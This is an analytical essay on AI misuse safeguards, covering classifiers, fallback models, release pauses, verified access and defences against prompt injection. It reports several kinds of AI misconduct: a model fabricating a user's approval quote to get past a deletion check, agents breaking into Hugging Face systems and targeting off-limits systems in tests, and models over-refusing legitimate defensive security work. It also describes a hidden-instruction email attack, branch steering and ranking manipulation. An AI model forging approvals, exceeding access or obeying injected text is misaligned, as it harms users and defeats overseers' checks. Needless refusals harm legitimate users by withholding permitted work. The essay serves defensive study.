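The safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5 points, or 8%, on tasks unrelated to hacking, in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. They cut the model's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5. The size of the drop is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", so customers may have lost less performance than the table suggests.

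There is less evidence on resistance to manipulation. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and about 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit without help from a weaker model. If exploits came at a steady rate of one per 25 hours, a test of that length would still find none about 5% of the time. The bug bounty for Fable 5 had run for more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. These results give no sign that Fable 5.1 is easier to manipulate than Fable 5, but the two tests looked for different things, so they cannot show that it is equally resistant.

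In one of Anthropic's tests with a strong attacker, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a weaker fallback model. That model's answers accounted for every successful attack, compared with none for the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 wrote. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier sends the most dangerous-looking requests to the weaker model. But Anthropic acknowledges that the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, which makes the whole system slightly less aligned than the strong model alone. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a fallback model that both resists manipulation and lacks dangerous skills.

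### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the same kind of safeguards. Three weeks later, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers still fell short of what Anthropic thinks stronger models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described its purpose as making sure that safety measures keep up with the pace of development.

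The announcement came with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, until January. Several news reports confused this delay with the release pause, but only the pause was about the filters. The training delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

In June, Anthropic had released the model with imprecise classifiers and accepted the false positives. The break-even rule suggests why that decision might change as models improve. In the earlier example, releasing Fable 5 behind blocks was better than waiting if each attack did less than $47.5 million of harm. Fable 5.2 is already good, so suppose the next model is worth only 5 cents more per conversation, instead of 10, but raises an attacker's chances by 20 percentage points instead of 10. With the same filters, the gain to users falls to $4.75 million and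 the number of extra attacks doubles to 0.4. Waiting is now better if each attack does more than about $12 million of harm. If the new model is also better at helping attackers get around the filters, that threshold falls further.

Anthropic's shares, first listed earlier that month, rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend. OpenAI joined the call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

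Safety researchers were less satisfied, though they wrote mostly about the training delay and Amodei's proposals for new laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but called the standard Anthropic wants others to copy "still woefully inadequate". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland called the announcement a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

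Amodei, whose company's newest models had been suspended by government order, also returned to the June argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that governments be able to block releases that present an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supported the power but doubted that any procedure could avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. The Amazon report is a good example because two weeks of joint testing did not end the public disagreement over whether it described a jailbreak.

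Some readers wondered whether Anthropic was giving up anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one person asked whether the company had simply finished a round of training and would have spent the next weeks refining the results anyway. A reply suggested that a whistleblower would expose such a pretence, and another comment noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from building models to safety work, which is expensive. Outsiders cannot easily check a training schedule, but the release pause is easier to check because they will see when Anthropic next releases a new frontier model. They can then compare the false positives and successful attacks on that model's filters with those of Fable 5.2.

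## OpenAI's partial answers, substitute models and verified users

When Anthropic's filters block a request, a weaker model often answers it, so a user blocked by mistake may still get a complete answer. Since August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to answer risky requests in part, leaving out the details that could do harm, so an OpenAI user may get an incomplete answer from a stronger model. OpenAI has also sent suspicious requests to weaker models, and it gives verified users versions that refuse less.

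### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI used to train its models to judge whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material. It fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. An attacker could therefore get the full details by rewording a refused request, and an honest user could be refused because of their wording.

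OpenAI introduced its replacement, safe-completion training, with GPT-5. The training has two stages:

1. A model reads the safety policy with each request and chooses between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI discards any unsafe answers and trains the new model to imitate the rest without seeing the policy.
2. The new model answers more requests, and two graders score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training then makes answers with a high reward more likely:

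reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a request has both honest and harmful uses, and the graders give these invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training favours the general explanation. But if the safety grader scored the full instructions 0.7, as only a borderline violation, their reward would rise to 0.70 and training would favour them instead. A grader that underestimates a subtle danger therefore trains the model to provide dangerous details.

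To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. Outside reviewers judged pairs of answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users, mostly about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models, refusal training → safe-completion | 87% → 90% | 30% → 53% |
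| o3 → GPT-5 | 85% → 90% | 32% → 56% |

The matched models were about equally safe, so the clearest gain was in helpfulness. GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, which probably explain some of its advantage. But its failures were milder. On biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the automated tests of the matched models, however, safe-completion did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. The test requests also came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the results describe average behaviour on sensitive topics and provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker could start with a general explanation and ask for the missing details one at a time. The graders score each answer separately, so they could miss dangerous instructions spread across several answers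 that each look safe.

In the break-even rule, partial answers lower *c*, the average cost of a wrongful block, much as fallback does. If a partial answer keeps 60% of the value of a full one, a block that would have cost $1 costs 40 cents, and the $20,000 break-even figure in the first example falls to $8,000. Someone who wants to understand how a type of attack works may lose almost nothing, but a security engineer who has to reproduce the attack may lose nearly all the value, because the partial answer leaves out the details the engineer needs.

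### What OpenAI requires before a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models that could cause severe harm through biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model it rates High in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it gives the model the higher rating, Critical, it must also have these safeguards during development.

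OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Or, given only a general goal, it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

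"Sufficiently" leaves the company a lot of discretion, since the standard sets no maximum rate for successful attacks or wrongful blocks. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* also points out that the framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because it might be Critical. Three days later it gave vetted users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer hacking requests. Both decisions complied with the framework because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High.

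OpenAI first applied its High cybersecurity safeguards in February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out. In March it extended the approach to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI rerouted high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

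Rerouting requests to a weaker model is a reasonable precaution when a developer is unsure how dangerous the stronger one is. If the two models are nearly equal, neither honest users nor attackers lose much. As the gap between the models grows, rerouting protects more against attackers, but honest users who are rerouted by mistake also lose more.

### If a rival releases first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

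The break-even rule supports this clause when attackers can easily get the same help from the rival, because uplift is then close to zero. Strict safeguards could also do harm by driving honest users to the less careful company. Since OpenAI would have to announce any change, outsiders could challenge its reasoning.

But uplift rarely falls to zero. If 100 attackers use OpenAI's products and 70 would switch to the rival when refused, strong safeguards still deny help to the other 30. The rival might also fix its model a month later, after OpenAI had weakened its own safeguards. OpenAI decides whether the two systems are comparable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

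The requirement to stay ahead of the rival also allows large reductions in protection. If the rival blocks none of the attacks and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 10% and still have the stronger safeguards. A third company with the same clause could then use OpenAI's 10% to justify lowering its own protection. The condition about severe harm should prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met. A better test would compare how much the two systems help with the same difficult tasks and set a date for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves.

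### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, then released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt work unrelated to security.

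OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. The model refuses some requests itself, and a fast classifier sends anything related to biology or cybersecurity to a slower model that can block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's activations and pauses the text if harm seems likely. The text stays paused until a separate check confirms or dismisses the warning. Pausing reduces a problem with Anthropic's early output classifier, which sometimes stopped an answer only after harmful text had reached the user.

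OpenAI can also make Astra itself more cautious with particular users. It trained the model to have a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use security requests, and it applies this setting to accounts that seem risky. Most customers avoid the extra refusals, but a harmless researcher whose account OpenAI misjudges could lose help with a whole category of work. A classifier's mistake, by comparison, might block a single request. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and may invite affected users to apply for verified access.

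Without its surrounding classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training. In separate tests of Astra with its safeguards, four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new ways to get help with writing exploits, and the company added defences against them.

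OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at handling unsafe requests and less prone to unnecessary refusals. In biology, however, there was a tradeoff. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, found these results with safeguards on:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99.0% | 95.3% |

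Astra's refusal rate was 16.7 percentage points higher on harmful requests and 3.7 points higher on harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, the extra refusals are worthwhile only when a harmful answer is more than about 220 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Detailed help with a biological weapon far exceeds that threshold, but a partial answer that an attacker could find in a textbook may not.

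GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, and OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity too. OpenAI disclosed that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, and that it had changed the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but said the change only partly made up for the loss. Because a new model can be less resistant than the last, a developer has to measure both attacks and wrongful refusals again at each release.

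Before the launch, outside testers also found that an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests to evade screening (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model would therefore rarely have refused such requests from an attacker who got past the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the weakness.

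The cyber safeguards also have to restrict strong hacking capabilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models found a way in and completed the exercise, which was the hardest of its kind that AISI had built.

### Why defenders pay for broad blocks

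In the cyber-defence competition that *Defensive Refusal Bias* studied, students defended live computer systems. The models refused prompts more often when they contained words such as "exploit". By type of task, they most often refused requests to make a system more secure (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%). They refused no requests to read through activity logs, which are seldom worded like an attacker's requests.

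A student who gets a refusal can reword the question or do the work by hand, but an automated defender may be unable to do either. The paper warns that the defender could leave a system exposed while reporting the job complete. Attackers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a model with fewer restrictions.

The models refused more often when students said they were authorised or on the competition's defending team, refusing 21.8% of those requests and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of requests that had both a claim of authorisation and a suspicious keyword.

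The models had some reason to distrust the claims, because an attacker can type them too. The value of such a claim depends on who is more likely to make it:

odds of an attacker after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make it ÷ share of defenders who make it)

Suppose one person in 1,000 who asks for an exploit is an attacker, and 60% of attackers but only 20% of defenders say they are authorised. Making that claim triples the odds that someone is an attacker, to about 3 in 1,000. If half of defenders but only 1% of attackers can pass an identity check, the odds that someone who passes is an attacker are about 1 in 50,000. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) similarly argues that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the system, separate from the user's text.

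The paper's own analysis suggests that the refusals depend more on a prompt's overall meaning than on the trigger words Campbell blames. A program that predicted refusals from overall meaning scored 0.827, where 0.5 is chance, while one that used only the keywords and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. Removing a few words from a filter's list would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

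The study used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its rates are out of date. It also included no real attackers and could not measure how much harm the refusals prevented. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from leading models.

### How verified access works

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for defenders, in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company admits that restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

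In August OpenAI split access, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general-purpose model with looser cyber filters, and Daybreak Red a model trained specifically for security research. Applicants verify their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the model, and OpenAI monitors their activity.

Blue makes a large difference to work that combines defence and attack, as OpenAI's results for Astra and its predecessor show:

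| Tasks completed | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised simulated attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Lifting the filters changes little for the most sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5% of these with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, because the model's own refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered through Red, completed 95.0%. A stolen Red account would therefore be much more useful to an attacker than a stolen Blue one. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes too short.

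Anthropic has similar programmes for security professionals and life scientists. Its approach with Mythos 5 resembles OpenAI's Blue tier, since it changes the filters and keeps the same model. OpenAI's Red tier also changes the trained refusals, which gives researchers more freedom but leaves fewer defences if the wrong person gets in. OpenAI is more cautious in biology, where it accepts only vetted organisations, than in cybersecurity, where individuals can apply for access. Even verified users can't get help in OpenAI's highest-risk categories.

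### Where verification can fail

Verification improves a developer's guess about who is asking, but some accounts will still end up serving attackers. Giving one more user access is worthwhile when

*b* × *c* > *m* × *u* × *H*

where *b* is the number of wrongful blocks the user avoids each year and *m* is the yearly chance that the account serves an attacker. The other symbols have the same meanings as before. Suppose a defender avoids 200 blocks a year at $10 each, the chance of misuse is 0.1%, and uplift is 10 percentage points. Access is worthwhile if an attack would do less than $20 million of harm.

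Since September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. If half of the 0.1% risk comes from stolen accounts and half from dishonest members, a key that prevented every account theft would raise the limit only to $40 million, because it would not stop a dishonest employee who already has one.

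The risk from insiders grows with the number of organisations that have access. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from a dozen founding partners in April to 150 organisations in June. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the annual chance of at least one failure rises from about 6% with 12 organisations to 53% with 150. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April had used a contractor's access, so a developer has to check its partners' suppliers as well as their staff.

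A verified person may also lack permission for a particular job. A penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, could pass an identity check and then use Daybreak against a company that never hired them. OpenAI could ask for proof of who owns the target, but defenders in the middle of an attack may not have time to provide it.

A model can also exceed its limits when its user is trustworthy. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. In a later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Verified access removes some of those safeguards, so OpenAI still has to monitor what the model does for honest customers. OpenAI says it trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which joined Daybreak in November, to stay within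 the limits that researchers set.

Checks that keep attackers out also exclude some legitimate defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies already in its programme, and that it declined to name the organisations. A large security company can assign staff to complete the paperwork and protect the accounts, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have to wait, even though a flaw in it could affect millions of people. The standard version of Astra would almost never help that volunteer prove that a flaw was exploitable.

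OpenAI is also restricting access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk. This probably stops some attackers, but a well-funded state can recruit someone with a passport from an unrestricted country, which an independent researcher defending a hospital in a restricted country can't do. OpenAI could exclude fewer such researchers by letting a trusted foreign institution vouch for them, or by limiting their access to work on a named piece of software.

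Verification also takes away privacy. Defenders' conversations can reveal flaws that their clients have not yet fixed, so stored records would be valuable to a thief. Someone who investigates government spyware may have good reason not to identify themselves to a foreign company. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can restrict one person without cutting off the whole business. If the business sends a code and keeps the person's name to itself, OpenAI can link repeated suspicious requests without learning who made them. But the code can't prove that the person is qualified, so it is better suited to catching misuse than to unlocking a less restricted model.

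## Agents that read untrusted text

Identity checks help a developer decide which users to trust, but they miss attackers who never open an account. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document for someone else's agent to read.

### A stranger's email in the inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. One message from a stranger contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to, and the user may still get a good summary.

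Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests does not help, because forwarding email is an ordinary task that a useful assistant has to perform. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could obey a hidden instruction that looks legitimate. The instruction is wrong only because a stranger wrote it, not the user, and the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. Models that follow instructions better can therefore be easier to attack, which the researchers saw in some versions of Google's Gemini.

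The right side of the break-even rule needs a small change for this kind of attack. The uplift *u* is close to 1, because the stranger could not have read the user's mail without the assistant. If *V* is the number of agents that read the hostile message, *s* the fall in its chance of success and *H* the harm to each victim, a defence is worthwhile when

*N* × *f* × *c* < *V* × *s* × *H*

*V* can be very large because sending email costs almost nothing. If the stranger's message reaches 10,000 inboxes and works on 1% of them, 100 victims losing $500 each adds up to $50,000 of harm. Someone who tries a jailbreak with a 1% success rate has to keep trying from accounts that the developer can ban. The stranger's 10,000 attempts run through the accounts of innocent users, so the developer has no attacker's account to ban.

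An average of 1% can also hide a much worse case. Perhaps every hostile email works on 1% of inboxes, or perhaps 99 emails in 100 never work and the last one works on every inbox. An attacker who can test drafts on an account of their own will look for that last email, and then has 10,000 victims instead of 100. Shi and colleagues describe the attacker's aim in the same way:

best attack = max over *x* of [ average over *q* and *d* of *S*(*q*, *d*, *x*) ]

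Here *x* is the hidden message, *q* is the user's request and *d* is the private data. *S* is 1 if the agent sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The attacker does not know *q* or *d* in advance, so the best message is the one that works on the most users.

### Training Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

Google DeepMind tested whether training could solve the problem. Shi and colleagues wrote thousands of invented conversations that contained a passport number, a social security number or a password reset code. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event. The researchers had hidden an instruction in it to send the private data to an attacker. They used three automated methods to refine the instruction's wording and tried the best versions on 500 new conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time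 in every setting. A highly successful instruction cost less than $10 to develop.

For Gemini 2.5, Google used adversarial training. The researchers put thousands of successful attacks into varied conversations and generated answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden one. They then trained the model to imitate those answers, and added reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show how well the lesson carried over. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number:

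| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which rewrites the most promising drafts | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, in which one model writes and another suggests changes | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a large improvement that still left the model easy to attack. Training stopped almost all attacks that relied on random text but did much less against fluent ones. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably offset part of the gain.

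Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time, so a developer who tested only the older attacks would have greatly underestimated the new model's vulnerability.

The training seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss on other tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers. Unlike training against jailbreaks, training against prompt injection doesn't require the model to refuse anyone, because the model should still do what the user asked.

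A ranking of chat answers is weak evidence about agents, though. Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a software manual. A model trained to distrust retrieved text might follow such instructions less reliably without losing any votes on LMArena.

Adding a warning to the prompt against revealing private information had a more obvious drawback, because it also forbids disclosures the user may want, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent. The researchers placed the warning after the retrieved text. On the calendar test, this reduced the success rate of tree search to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for the trained Gemini 2.5. Even at 6.2%, an email that reached 10,000 agents would succeed against about 620. The researchers also suspect that the warning would work less well against attacks with several steps.

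### Asking the user, or turning features off

If a model can't reliably tell whose instruction it is following, the software around it can ask the user before sending anything outside the account. A request to forward a month of messages to an unknown address would look odd to a user who had only asked for a summary.

Asking users for confirmation too often can make the defence both more expensive and less effective. Suppose an assistant performs a million tasks a day, and 5% of them involve sending something. Each confirmation takes ten seconds, worth about 8.3 cents of the user's time, so confirming every send costs about $4,200 a day. If this stops 90 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example, it breaks even when each attack would do about $46 of harm to its victim. If the assistant asks before all million tasks, the cost rises to about $83,000, and users will start to click "yes" without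 reading. If they then catch only 30 attacks, the break-even harm rises to about $2,800 per victim.

The software also has to collect the approval directly from the user. An internal Anthropic system required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something. Claude Fable 5.1 got past this check by supplying a made-up quotation in which the user approved the deletion. Nobody had attacked the model. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but an attacker would try to make them more common.

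Anthropic's browser agent has automated checks that don't interrupt the user. Probes inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a hidden instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both. The drawback for the user is that the classifier blocks some harmless actions by mistake. Anthropic's injection tests counted only attacks, so they don't measure how often this happens.

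OpenAI offers a stricter option that does not depend on detecting attacks. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits or switches off features that could let data leave a conversation. With this setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also affects images in answers, file downloads, live connections to other services, Deep Research and Agent Mode. Images matter because loading one from the web sends a request to an outside computer, and an attacker can hide data in that request.

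Lockdown Mode makes it much harder for an attacker to get a user's data out of ChatGPT, but a hidden instruction can still influence ChatGPT's output, for example by making a summary misleading. Workspace administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, that staff need for their work. Each exception restores some usefulness but may also give an attacker a way to extract data.

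OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company says most users do not need it. Suppose the setting costs a user $20 of usefulness a month. If the user has a one in 100,000 chance each month of losing data to a prompt injection, the setting is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $2 million. For an executive whom attackers often target, the chance might be one in 1,000, which lowers the threshold to $20,000. Making the setting optional lets the executive accept the inconvenience without imposing it on everyone else.

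Other users have to judge the danger themselves, although OpenAI is much better placed to measure it. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, such as internet access for its coding agent Codex, and plans to remove each label when its defences improve. The labels are easy to add but don't stop attacks by themselves.

### CaMeL: keeping the stranger's text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted text from choosing how to use them. Suppose the user says, "Summarise my unread email and send the summary to my manager." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

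1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and labels it with its origin.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter gives the summary a label that records where its contents came from.
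5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the label and the recipient against a security policy. It might allow text based on internal email to go to a colleague but not to an outsider.

The program for this request would look roughly like this:

```
emails = get_unread_emails()
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

If the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward a month of messages, the second model reads it but can't send anything. The planning model, which could write a line that forwards them, never receives the email. The attack fails even if both models are easy to fool, because it relies on an action that is not in the program.

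The labels let CaMeL permit a tool for some data and forbid it for other data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker can steal data by having the agent write a plausible message, and a rule that only permits or forbids email would have to block all email to prevent this.

Labels have to stay attached when a model rewrites the text. In *SPA* (2026), a related design, anything the reading model produces keeps the restrictions of everything it read. A summary of a stranger's email is therefore as untrusted as the email itself, however harmless it looks. If a model could remove the label by classifying the text as safe, an attacker would only have to fool that model.

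CaMeL does not guarantee that the summary is true. The stranger can write that the finance department has changed its bank details, and the manager may receive that claim in an otherwise accurate summary. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a related problem, which it calls judgement manipulation. An agent that ranks products has to read their descriptions, and a seller can write one that leads the agent to rank a bad product first. The agent takes no forbidden action and never mistakes the description for a command.

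An attacker can also exploit choices that are already in the program. Suppose the plan is to buy a ticket if the page shows a price below $100 and to keep looking otherwise. A hostile page can display a false price and trigger the purchase. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper also explains that security policies are hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, while a function called "send email" has a clear meaning.

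The main drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user says, "Do what my landlord's email asks", the planning model can't write the program without the contents of the email. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which the reading model passes back only restricted information about the text. For example, its output might be limited to "reply needed" or "no reply needed". The stranger could then cause an unnecessary reply but could not dictate a new instruction. Restricting the information further makes the agent safer but reduces the number of tasks it can complete.

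Suppose this separation makes the assistant fail an extra 10% of its million daily tasks, at a cost of $1 each, or $100,000 a day. If separation prevents the 100 successful attacks in the earlier example, it breaks even at $1,000 of harm per victim. If the attacker has found an email that works on all 10,000 inboxes, it breaks even at $10 per victim. Separation is therefore most valuable when the developer fears an attacker who will adapt to the model, which is also when average success rates are least informative.

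*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The results for Gemini fit that view but do not prove it. Shi and colleagues recommend both approaches, because a well-trained model can resist some of the misleading text that CaMeL lets through, and CaMeL can stop an action the model was fooled into attempting.

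A developer can use different defences for different tasks. An assistant could run routine summaries from a fixed plan and ask for confirmation when a task needs more freedom. Most users would then see few interruptions, and the assistant could still answer the landlord's email.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against hidden instructions in three settings. The coding tests used two versions of an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The computer-use test, in which the model operates a screen with a pointer and keyboard, used the same kind of attacker. For the browser test, professional testers had developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5:

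| Test | Fable 5.1 | With added safeguards | Opus 5 | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The added safeguards were probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and auto mode in the browser test. The Opus 5 figures are with extended reasoning, which is always on in Fable 5.1.

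Every row includes responses from fallback models. Fable 5.1's cyber classifier sent 95% of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in the earlier coding test, 64% in the stronger one and about 10% in the computer-use test. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, and Opus 5 took over in another 5% because of the biology classifier.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 made the coding results much worse, because attacks in the stronger test succeeded against Opus 4.8 nearly nine times in ten and never against Fable 5.1 itself. A safeguard that Anthropic added to stop users from misusing the model therefore exposed honest users to attacks by third parties. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after fallback. The other 8 were among the roughly 920 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled without fallback, a success rate of about 0.9%.

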